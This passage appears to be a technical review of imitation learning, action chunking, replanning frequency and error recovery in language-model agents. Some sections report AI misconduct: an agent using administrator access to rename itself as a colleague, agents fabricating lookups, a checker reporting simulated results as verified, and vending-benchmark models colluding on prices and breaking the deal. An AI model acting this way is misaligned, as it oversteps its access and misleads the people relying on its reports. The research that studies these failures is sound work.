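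Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured covariate shift in agents that fix software bugs. They used two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned by cloning an expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On ten problems, they ran each student and the expert 50 times. They then converted the history at each turn into a vector and measured the distance between the students' vectors and the expert's. The distance dipped slightly over the first ten turns, rose sharply until about turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Random subsets of the expert's runs stayed close to one another throughout.

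Their remedy is a simplified form of DAgger. The student starts working on a bug, and at a random turn among the first 30 the expert takes over for the rest of the run. Nobody tells the expert that another model did the earlier work. In one run, the student searched for the bug for 29 turns without finding it, then the expert found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The researchers keep only the runs whose final code passes the tests and train the student only on the expert's part. Unlike ordinary DAgger, this filtering checks whether the expert's corrections led to a solution.

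The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of them before this training. After training on 961 corrected runs and 961 expert-only runs, it solved 39.0%, 23 more problems than after training on 2,000 expert-only runs. Adding more expert-only runs raised the score to 40.0%. Lauffer and colleagues present this as the best result for its class. That claim is less certain because the developers of a rival model of the same size report 40.2%, although Lauffer and colleagues measured only 36.4% when they ran that model.

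On-policy data was useful because it showed the student how the expert would respond to its mistakes, not because it contained the mistakes. When the training also included the student's own steps from before the handover, the score was only 31.8%, and nearly all of the gain disappeared. Training only on the student's own successful runs made the 32-billion-parameter model worse, even though the researchers had removed runs in which a model kept repeating an action or rereading files. Some of these repetitive runs still passed the tests, and when the researchers left them in the corrected data, the score fell from 40.0% to 36.4%.

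Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. They trained Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. At each turn, the system randomly executed either the student's action or the teacher's, choosing the teacher's less often as training went on. Whichever action it executed, it recorded the teacher's and trained the student on that.

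The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that each student solved. Li and colleagues used 466 of the 500 problems because the other 34 would not run on their system.

| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
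| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the strongest of the existing methods, the student works alone and learns to match the teacher's word probabilities in the situations it reaches. DAgger with mixed turns beat it by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger. These gains, about 18 and 17 more problems solved, could be partly due to luck, but DAgger was ahead for both students and on a separate set of 100 problems. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative because reinforcement learning trained on only 293 problems, while DAgger drew on a pool of 2,338.

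On-policy distillation did only half a point better than cloning for the smaller student, even though it trained entirely on the student's own situations. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weak student soon getting hopelessly stuck when it works alone, so that much of the teacher's advice covers situations from which the student can learn little. Mixing in the teacher's actions takes the run further and gives the student practice with the later stages of a task. Early in training, after about 3,000 samples with each method, the smaller student solved 20 of 100 test problems with DAgger and 13 with on-policy distillation.

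Li and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came from reducing covariate shift. They let the smaller student work alone and measured how far its word probabilities differed from the teacher's in the same situations. With cloning, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The rise with cloning is what we would expect from covariate shift, since more training on the teacher's runs had made the student imitate the teacher less closely in the situations the student reached by itself.

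The agents still failed on most problems. After DAgger training, the smaller student submitted a fix for 97.9% of the problems, compared with 52.1% before any training, but most of its failed submissions were wrong solutions. It had learned to work through to the end of a task more reliably than to find the right answer.

### Someone has to know the right action

All these methods need a source of correct answers for situations that a competent expert normally avoids. Pomerleau could calculate them, and in the Mario experiment a planner with access to the game's inner workings supplied them. For small language models, a larger one can act as the teacher, but developers of the most capable model have no better model to use. Lauffer and colleagues suggest using human experts, or the same model with more computing time or with hints that it won't have in use. Each could improve on the learner's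 first attempt, but only if the teacher can work out how to recover.

An expert can also be a poor teacher because it knows more than the learner. If it sees the exact state of the world, it never has to act to gain information, so a learner that copies it doesn't learn the exploratory moves that Feldbaum's dual control calls for. When Song and colleagues added random noise to their robots' movements, DAgger generally fell further behind reinforcement learning, which had no expert to copy. The best expert for a robot was not always the one trained at that robot's noise level. Experts trained with more noise were easier to copy, probably because their actions varied less across similar situations.

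Right answers may not be enough either. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a study of language models that write programs to simulate games, used a DAgger-like procedure to teach a rule that rarely came into play. The model still couldn't infer the rule from examples that clearly revealed it. Collecting more data from the model's own situations could not fix this, because covariate shift was not the cause.

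Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher, but it needs many attempts and quick scores, which are available when the task is fixing software bugs. A company two years into a failing expansion abroad can't make many attempts or score them quickly, and its directors may disagree about whether to withdraw, cut prices or wait. An AI system could observe the sales figures every day and still have had no training in what to do next, because nobody knew the right answer for earlier companies in that position.

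## How often to observe and replan

An agent that observes and replans more often does not always perform better. In the ship example, checking the position ten times as often cut the final miss to a tenth. But many of the best robots that learn by imitation choose a sequence of actions after each observation and carry out part of it without looking again, and they often do worse if they observe more often.

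### Action chunking

In action chunking, the policy uses the latest camera images to predict a sequence of actions, say the next 15. The robot carries out the first few without using any new images, and then the policy receives new images and predicts another 15. The execution horizon is the number of actions the robot carries out before the next prediction. At an execution horizon of 1, the robot uses only the first action of each prediction.

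Two systems from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, made action chunking popular. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) that nearly every large robot-training project since ACT has used it. Robots typically do badly when they decide again at every step, best at an intermediate horizon, and worse again when they act too long without new observations. Some leading systems act for half a second to a second without them.

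*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this pattern is specific to imitation learning. Robots that use reinforcement learning or model predictive control do best when they replan as often as possible. Computation time partly explains the pattern, because a robot with several actions queued can keep moving while its policy computes the next ones. But the inverted U also appears in simulators that pause while the policy computes.

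### Whether fewer decisions mean less compounding

The usual explanation is that a robot that decides a tenth as often has a tenth as many chances to respond badly to a situation its training did not cover. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical theory of how executing actions without new observations can help. The theory applies to open-loop stable systems, where a disturbance dies away if the agent does not respond to it. Many robot arms behave this way because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them.

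Observing less often can reduce drift, as the earlier model without noise, $e_{t+1} = (a-k)\,e_t$, shows. Suppose $a=0.5$, so a deviation halves at every step if left alone. The learner copies the expert well on the expert's own path, but off that path it pushes the arm further out by 60% of the deviation it sees, so $k=-0.6$. If it observes at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Now suppose it observes only at every fourth step, and only the first action of each run of four contains this error. The deviation then changes by a factor of $1.1 \times 0.5^3$, or about 0.14, over four steps and soon becomes negligible.

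Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, if the runs are long enough, the learner's total error stays within a fixed multiple of its error on the expert's demonstrations, however long the task lasts. The required length grows only with the logarithm of certain constants of the system, so the runs can be quite short. The proof assumes that the predicted actions would stabilise some imagined version of the system, which need not be accurate.

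In an unstable system, the deviation keeps growing until the next observation. Chunking failed badly when Zhang and colleagues tried it on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, without a stabilising controller.

Their main evidence in favour comes from Tool Hang, a difficult simulated task for a robot arm. The expert was a program that used no memory and always acted the same way in the same state, and the learner could see the full state, so it had all the information the expert had. Carrying out slightly longer runs of actions still raised success greatly, while predicting longer runs without carrying them out helped much less. Success fell again for the longest runs, in which the arm acted for about a second and a half without new observations.

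### Blind execution as a substitute for memory

Zeng and colleagues propose a different main cause. Most robot policies see only the last one or two images, while the people they copy remember what they have been doing. Suppose a person lining up a gear waits for nine steps and pushes on the tenth. Nearly every moment of the pause looks the same to a policy that sees only two images. If it learns the right proportions of waiting and pushing, it will push with a probability of one in ten at each step, so it has a 12% chance of still waiting after 20 steps. Real policies can do worse, because a policy that repeats a movement once tends to repeat it many times. A policy that predicts the wait and the push together, and carries out both without observing again, gets the timing right.

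To test this, the researchers used four simulated tasks: screwing a leg into a table top, pushing a T-shaped block into position, fitting a gear onto a shaft, and doing any four of seven kitchen chores. The policies saw two images, predicted 15 actions and carried out between one and 15 of them. Some policies learned from people and others from automated experts with no hidden memory. In the kitchen task, the automated expert followed a randomly chosen order of chores, so the researchers told the learner the order, which it could not otherwise have seen.

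With human demonstrations, all four tasks showed the inverted U, with success rising and then falling as the execution horizon grew. With memoryless experts, a horizon of 1 was best in all four, and success fell almost steadily as the horizon grew. The researchers then gave the automated expert for the table-leg task a hidden memory, and the inverted U returned. This expert paused for up to 16 steps, followed a hidden set of offsets from its usual path, and repeated its alignment movements a hidden number of times.

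The failures also fit this explanation. Policies with short memories and short horizons repeatedly lined up the table leg without gripping it. In the kitchen, one such policy reached for the light switch, changed course towards a knob and collided with it.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding errors on the table-leg task by using more demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, even the learner with a memoryless expert did best at a horizon of 4, but the best horizon changed little between 200 and 1,000. They also tried a variant of DAgger in which an expert takes over from the point where a run went wrong. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections, and one person marked the point of failure in 1,500 failed runs. This shifted the preference slightly towards shorter horizons when the expert was memoryless, but not noticeably when it had hidden memory. The corrections fixed many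 missed insertions but not the endless alignment, because the expert still had a memory that the learner lacked.

If blind execution makes up for a short memory, policies with a longer memory should not need it. On the table leg task, with 200 human demonstrations, the best horizon was 6 for policies given two images and 1 or 2 for those given 16 or 20. The pattern was the same in the other simulated tasks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the automated expert with hidden memory, the best long-memory policies succeeded 93.2% of the time at horizons below 4, compared with 90.6% for the best two-image policy, at a horizon of 6.

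The researchers then trained a real two-armed robot on two delicate jobs, tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the slip. They used more than 500 human demonstrations for each job. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, with the robot taking ten actions a second.

| Task | Images in memory | Horizon 2 | Horizon 4 | Horizon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
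| One pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| One pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| One pill | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper slip | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that, with enough memory and data, the most reactive policies perform best. The evidence that they beat the best blind policies is weak. They won by three successes in 20 on the pill task and one in 20 on the paper task. Their 2.6-point lead in simulation, from 500 runs of each policy, could also be luck. The evidence that memory changes the best horizon is much stronger, because the effect was in the same direction across six tasks. In both real-world tasks, going from two images to eight raised success at a horizon of 2 and lowered it at a horizon of 8.

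Longer memory can also make a policy worse. Success at the shortest horizon fell when the robot's memory grew from 8 to 12 images, and in a second simulator long memory made the block-pushing policies substantially worse overall. A policy that takes in more images encounters more unfamiliar combinations of them, so it needs more demonstrations.

### Reconciling the robot experiments

This account doesn't easily explain Tool Hang, where blind execution helped even though the expert had no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that Zhang and colleagues used only 50 or 100 demonstrations. The second is that their expert succeeded only about 70% of the time and they kept only its successes, which may have looked like the work of an expert with hidden information. Nobody has tested these explanations on Tool Hang, but the table-leg result with 100 demonstrations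 supports the first. Compounding probably matters most when data are scarce, with hidden memory becoming more important as data increase.

Lazzati and colleagues tested more directly whether chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions. They built delayed policies, which decide at every step but use an image from several steps earlier. If chunking helps for that reason, a delayed policy should do no better than an ordinary one, because it makes just as many decisions.

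| Method | Libero-90 (90 tasks) | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| Decide every step, current image | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Action chunking | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Decide every step, delayed image | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| Decide every step, random delay | 93.6% | 71.8% |

An old image can help because it predates the policy's latest errors and because it lets the policy time a pause. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, delay and chunking give the same guarantee against compounding. But neither benefit of an old image explains why a single delay did so much worse than chunking on Tool Hang. They attribute this gap to the chunking policy learning to predict each action from many different delays and using all of them, which works like consulting a group of predictors. Random delays also matched or beat chunking in three tasks on a real arm. At 50 to 60 decisions a second,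 however, delayed policies could not replace chunking.

These researchers doubt that longer memory is a complete solution because, unlike chunking, it may not reduce compounding errors or give the benefit of many predictors. They also report that policies given a long history usually perform very poorly, probably because they need more data. But they trained on 50 demonstrations per real task, a tenth as many as Zeng and colleagues used, which may explain much of the disagreement over how well such policies work. All three studies, which concern policies that copy an expert, give little reason to think that fresh observations would harm an agent that remembers what it was doing and has learned how to respond.

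### Language models that replan

A language model planning for a robot uses much larger steps, such as "pick up the lemon". *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on four simulated tabletop tasks. The robot had to put objects in the right places while following rules about the order. Only the robot could move objects, so any surprises came from its own actions.

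One planner wrote a single plan and never revised it. The other three replanned after any failed action, and one of them also replanned halfway through the task, while another also replanned after every two actions. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, the robot completed on average about 25% of attempts without replanning, 40% when it replanned only after failures, 50% when it also replanned halfway through, and 55% when it also replanned after every two actions.

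Wang and colleagues conclude that more frequent replanning is not clearly better. The shortest interval had the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of those results were statistically significant. With about 50 trials per combination, many real differences would not reach significance, so the overall pattern favours frequent replanning more than their conclusion suggests. However, the planners that replanned more often were also allowed to write more plans. In one striking exception, Llama succeeded at packing coloured boxes into a basket 80% of the time when it replanned only after failures, but 31% when it replanned every two actions.

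Showing the model its previous plan and a record of which actions had worked mattered more. This raised completion in 21 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 28 percentage points in those 21. When Gemini packed the boxes and replanned every two actions, it succeeded 78% of the time with the old plan and 18% without it. Some of the benefit probably came from the record of failures. Seeing the old plan made the models less likely to introduce new mistakes in the order of actions, but also less likely to fix mistakes already there.

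In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often agents replanned while giving them a new observation at every step. The agents used each observation to choose their next action but wrote a new plan only at set intervals. The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and on a maze-like task in which the agent sees only nearby points. On both tasks, performance peaked at an intermediate planning frequency, and agents that planned at every step did worse. In the maze, the agent that planned at every step also backtracked most often.

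### What replanning costs

Paglieri and colleagues propose that an agent should replan when the expected gain from a new plan exceeds the cost of making it. The first cost is computation. A simple model shows how it sets the best interval. Suppose a deviation follows a random walk between corrections, so its variance is $j\sigma^2$ at $j$ steps after the last one. If the agent replans and fully corrects the deviation every $n$ steps, the average variance is $\sigma^2(n+1)/2$. With a penalty equal to the squared deviation and a cost of $c$ for each replanning, the average cost per step is

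$$\frac{c}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2(n+1)}{2},$$

which is lowest at $n = \sqrt{2c}/\sigma$. If replanning costs $50\sigma^2$, the agent should do it every ten steps. Making it four times cheaper, or doubling the typical size of the disturbances, would halve the interval.

Computation also takes time. The delay is harmless in a game that waits for the player, but a real robot arm may keep moving slightly while the policy computes, so the new plan starts from a position the arm has already left.

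Replanning can also waste work already done. A builder who changes the design of a house after pouring the foundations may have to break them up, so a design that would have been better at the start may no longer be worth switching to. An agent that compares plans only by their final results, and ignores the work lost by switching, will switch too readily.

Repeated switching can waste far more steps than a single switch. Suppose an agent stands midway between two equally good goals, each ten steps away. If it commits to one, it arrives in ten steps. If it chooses again at every step, and errors in its estimates make each choice a coin toss, it takes 100 steps on average. The robot that veered between the light switch and the knob had a similar problem. Paglieri and colleagues model this loss as proportional to $f(1-Q)$, where $f$ is how often the agent replans and $Q$ is the average quality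 of its plans, from 0 to 1. By this formula, a better planner loses less by replanning often, so the best interval for these older models may be too long for newer ones.

Finally, an agent that responds to every measurement also responds to measurement errors. In the model of a ship with a poor receiver, the crew did better when it corrected only part of each apparent drift. Replanning requires the same caution, because one bad month of sales may be chance, and late figures make overreaction more likely.

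### When commitment beats revision

An agent should keep its plan when the apparent advantage of a new one is smaller than the work it would lose by switching plus the likely error in comparing the two. This is often true when little has changed since the last plan or when the options are about equally good. Keeping the plan also helps when the agent can't remember why it chose that plan. Replanning is more useful after an action fails or an observation contradicts the plan. Waiting is especially harmful in an unstable system, where deviations grow until the agent corrects them.

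Telling a language model to follow such a rule did not work well. When Paglieri and colleagues asked models to plan only when necessary, they often planned either at every step or never. The researchers therefore trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide when to plan. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 Crafter games played by the 70-billion-parameter model, which had planned every two to 12 steps. They then used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each token the small model used for planning.

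The trained model scored 0.387, against 0.379 for the larger model without training, and produced 85% fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens is the more notable result, because the scores are too close to separate the two models and only the small one had practised the game. The imitation stage was essential, since without it a model that practised with planning did worse than one that practised without planning. Reinforcement learning also raised the share of plans that the agent completed from 16% to 20%, and the share that it dropped for good reason from 35% to 41%, as judged by a language model. When Paglieri and colleagues raised the penalty, the agent planned less often and lost little in score, which suggests that practice had made some of its written plans unnecessary.

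## Whether language-model agents notice and repair their errors

Replanning after something goes wrong is useful only if the agent can tell that something has gone wrong. The fifth premise of the argument for replanning assumes that it can, and that it can also repair the damage. Suppose a travel-booking agent misreads a request for a trip in June, writes July in its plan, and books a hotel and a hire car for July. To put this right, it needs four abilities:

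1. Receiving contrary evidence, such as a hotel confirmation that shows the July dates.
2. Noticing that the dates conflict with the customer's request.
3. Finding the original fault, which is the wrong month in the plan and not a mistake by the hotel.
4. Repairing the fault and its effects, by correcting the plan and changing both bookings.

An agent that notices the problem but changes only the hotel leaves the customer without a car, and it will book the next item for July too. If an agent uses the four abilities in order, the share of faults it repairs is

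$$P(\text{evidence}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{evidence}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{noticed}) \times P(\text{repaired} \mid \text{found}).$$

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time at each of the four stages of repairing an error, it repairs only 41% of its errors. Multiplying the success rates gives a rough estimate, because agents sometimes skip a stage, for example by retrying until something works.

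### Faults in 95 failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which had administrator access to the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. Two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake, but it did not correct it and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

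That run comes from a separate collection. The main study covers 95 failed runs of six systems in which several language-model agents share a task, such as answering a question from the web or writing a program. For each run, a fresh instance of the language model Claude read the complete record and followed a written protocol to note where the fault began, what contradicted it and how the agents responded. Nobody has measured how well people would agree with these notes. As a partial check, the researchers compared them with existing human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, which Claude had not seen. Claude's starting point was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. It came earlier than the label in 37 runs, often because the plan already contained the wrong assumption behind the labelled step, and later in 11.

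In those 88 runs, the median fault began 18% of the way through, and the failure appeared after another 67% of the run. The largest group of faults (42%) consisted of bad decisions by agents that had enough information to make good ones. Another 26% were fabrications, such as falsely claiming to have looked something up.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none removed the error completely and only four removed part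 of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents soon got stuck again in a slightly different way.

These figures describe how correction fails, but they can't show how often it succeeds. If 1,000 runs each contained one fault and the agents repaired 900 of them, a study of the 100 failed runs would find no successful repairs. The protocol also required Claude to record the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, so the agents almost certainly hadn't repaired the fault it recorded. Even these failed runs contained some successful repairs. In most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the fault later than the human label, the labelled step was a real error that the agents fixed before a different one caused the failure.

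Some runs also ended before the agents could correct anything more. In 16 of the 29 longest-running cases, from a system called Magentic-One, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

### How often agents recover

Studies that include successful runs give a better estimate of how often agents repair their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents browsed websites or worked with documents and spreadsheets. Two language models labelled the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every label. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%, without outside help. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error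 and resolved it by carrying on with the task.

Repairing only some errors did little good. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired some and 21% when they repaired none. Easier tasks probably account for part of the gap, because they make both repair and completion more likely.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* uses a stricter test. A step counts as a mistake only if it leads away from every route to a solution, and an agent counts as recovering only if it still completes the whole task. Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed it. When they did notice, an error message had usually prompted them. Without a visible failure, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

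The same study suggests that good feedback can make up for an agent's failure to notice its errors. Agents fixing software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests pointed them back to the problem. Agents working in a computer terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. The study attributes this lower rate to weaker feedback, though the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty.

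Mistakes also tended to come in runs. In the software tasks, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Self-conditioning could contribute to this, and so could later steps building on the earlier error.

### Separating the abilities by experiment

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested noticing and repairing separately by giving agents different amounts of help with the same error. They collected errors that agents had made on their own and saved the state of the task just after each one. Twelve models then continued from these saved states. Many of the errors were silent. For example, an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message that the operation succeeded.

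Each model was tested on each error under four conditions: no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, and a plan for repairing it. The table shows results for 38 errors in simulated customer service for telephone and banking customers. A full recovery means the agent corrected the error, told the customer about it and finished the original task within the company's rules.

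| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: fully recovered | Other 11 models: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 21% | 0% |
| Notice of an error | 29% | 24% | 0% |
| Location of the error | 37% | 29% | 0% |
| Repair plan | 42% | 34% | 9% |

These rates look worse than they are, because the researchers had found a working fix for only 18 of the 38 errors. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from 13 of those 18. Across all the environments it worked in, its full recovery rate was 16% without help and 27% with a plan.

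For the other 11 models, failing to notice the error can't have been the only obstacle, because telling them about it and identifying the exact action made no difference in the customer-service tasks. The plan added both an explanation of what the action had changed and a way to undo it, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two these models lacked. Even with both, they usually failed. Most of the errors also came from other models, so the results measure how well an agent repairs errors it inherits, which may differ from how well it repairs its own.

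### Self-correction without outside feedback

Models face a harder task in intrinsic self-correction, where they review their own answers without new evidence. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) recounts an influential 2023 result by Huang and colleagues, who found that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way. Accuracy could even fall, since a model that doubts a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reports that work from 2024 identified finding errors, more than fixing them, as the main difficulty.

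Later research suggested that models had some ability to correct themselves but rarely used it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Tsui, which found that models had a "blind spot" that made them worse at correcting errors in their own output than errors from an outside source. Adding the word "Wait" led models to make some of the corrections they had missed. Tsui traced the problem to training data that contained few examples of anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves.

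The 2023 result therefore no longer describes what models can do, but self-correction is still unreliable when nothing signals an error. Agents caught one unprompted mistake in seven, and a strong model corrected 24% of mostly silent errors. These rates are better than the early results would suggest but still far below what premise 5 requires. A July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues still treats the need for outside evidence as an established finding.

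The errors that better models still make may also be harder to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that the stronger model avoided the shallow errors, so the errors it did make were deeper. All the models compared are old.

### How much feedback helps

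*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of telling a model what is wrong with its plan. The model planned household tasks of about 12 actions each for a simulated robot, such as fetching objects and running appliances. Before the robot moved, a program simulated the plan and looked for actions that couldn't work, such as taking an object out of a closed fridge. The program then sent the model a description of the failure, and the model wrote a new plan.

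| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, no feedback | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| Failures returned to the model | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| Automatic repairs only | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| Automatic repairs, remaining failures returned | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Returning failures to the smaller model more than doubled its success rate. The program supplied the evidence, detected the conflict and identified the faulty action, so of the four abilities the model needed only repair. Repair was still difficult for small models. In many cases, however, the failure determined the fix. For example, a robot that is too far from a cup to grasp it has to move to the cup. A program that made such repairs itself needed only one call to the model, and it did better than feedback alone with the smaller model and about as well with the larger one.

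Part of the gain from feedback may come from retrying. If attempts were independent, a check that only accepted or rejected plans would raise a 21.8% success rate to about 71% over five attempts. Real attempts at the same task are not independent. The study did not test an accept-or-reject check, so it doesn't show how much the descriptions of the failures added.

On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, the full system also raised the success rates of stronger models, from 24.6% to 99.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 38.6% to 99.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. The conditions were close to ideal, because the program had access to the rules of the simulated house and caught bad plans before they had any effect. An agent that detects a mistake only after acting may have more to undo.

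### Training agents to recover

Outside feedback isn't always available, so Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, tried to train the agent to notice and repair its own errors. They first ran Qwen3-8B normally on two sets of tasks that required software tools. A stronger model judged the runs and found errors in 84% of them. The agent corrected 19% of its faulty steps, and corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained any.

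Their training method works as follows:

1. The agent attempts each task several times.
2. A program looks for points where attempts with identical histories took different actions and earned different scores. It also looks for places where an attempt went round in a loop.
3. A stronger model compares the actions and writes a hint about what to reconsider.
4. The agent resumes the poor attempt from a saved point, with the hint, and finishes the task.
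5. Reinforcement learning encourages the new actions if they earned a better score than the original attempt, and discourages them if they earned a worse one. The program removes the hint at this stage, so that the agent learns to act this way without one.

One trained agent had to set a budget of 20,000 yuan in a system that worked in dollars. It converted the amount but still entered 20,000. On its next turn, it noticed the mismatch and changed the limit to $2,857.14, using evidence already in its record. Most of the failed runs that Wang and Wen's team studied also had evidence of the error in the record, but the agents didn't use it.

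Training with ReflectPO raised the agent's overall score from 39.6% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning. A version without recovery attempts, but with a better method of assigning credit to individual actions, reached 43.2%, so practising recovery explains only part of the difference. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors but hardly changed the share that the agent repaired. ReflectPO raised that share by about 2.5 percentage points more than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but the agent still left most of its errors unrepaired.

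### Repairing the cause instead of the symptom

An agent that notices a problem may still repair the wrong thing. Song and Cai (2026), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, represent a failed plan as a network. Each node is a step, and each link shows that one step depends on another. Errors can affect both, since an agent may have a wrong fact or may rely on the wrong earlier result. Let $x_t$ be the size of the errors in the steps and $y_t$ the size of the errors in the links. A simple numerical example of their model is

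$$x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 0.2y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.2x_t + 0.9y_t.$$

Either kind of error alone would shrink by 10% at each step. But each also increases the other, so if both start at the same size, they grow by 10% at each step instead. Preventing them from increasing each other would help the rest of the task more than reducing whichever error currently looks larger.

The ReCore method estimates how strongly each part of a network of steps amplifies errors. It then selects a small connected group of steps whose repair would most reduce that amplification, and gives only this group to a language model. In a test on artificial networks of about 26 steps, GPT-4o mini identified the original fault 50% of the time from ReCore's selection and 24% of the time from the whole network. When it saw only the step with the largest visible error, it succeeded less than 1% of the time, because that step's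 error was usually a consequence of the original fault.

The result supports looking for the cause in earlier steps, but the artificial networks came with a measured error for every step, which a working agent rarely has. Song and Cai also tried ReCore on 30 records of real failures without such measurements. It selected about two steps per record on average, and in 80% of cases these included the step that people had marked as the mistake. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer models may need less help with long records. However, in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in only 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. A model with only 4 billion parameters did better after training on examples that people had labelled, so this ability seems to depend heavily on training.

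### Running a simulated business for a year

Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, shows that uncorrected errors can derail a very long task. An agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, and each decision, such as what to order or how much to charge, is fairly simple. Yet according to Wang and Wen's team, every model in the original 2025 test had runs that went off track because the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck repeating itself.

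A second version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. A model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, and even the top models earn a small fraction of that.

In August 2026, Andon Labs reported on a version in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon undercut it. The balance isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 estimate, because competition reduces what each machine can earn.

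The scores are also an indirect measure of error correction. A model could keep perfect track of its orders and still make little money because it negotiates badly. Newer models can evidently keep a business going for a simulated year, but a bank balance doesn't show how many mistakes they made or how they dealt with them.

### How stronger models recover

Stronger models make fewer errors and repair a larger share of them. In the desktop tasks that Duan and colleagues studied, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 588 errors in 304 runs and repaired 45.6% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, made 343 errors in 339 runs and repaired 65.9%. Unrepaired errors fell from about 1.05 per run to 0.35. The median repair took two steps for both models. The later model repaired more errors even on tasks where both models made some, though their errors were not necessarily the same.

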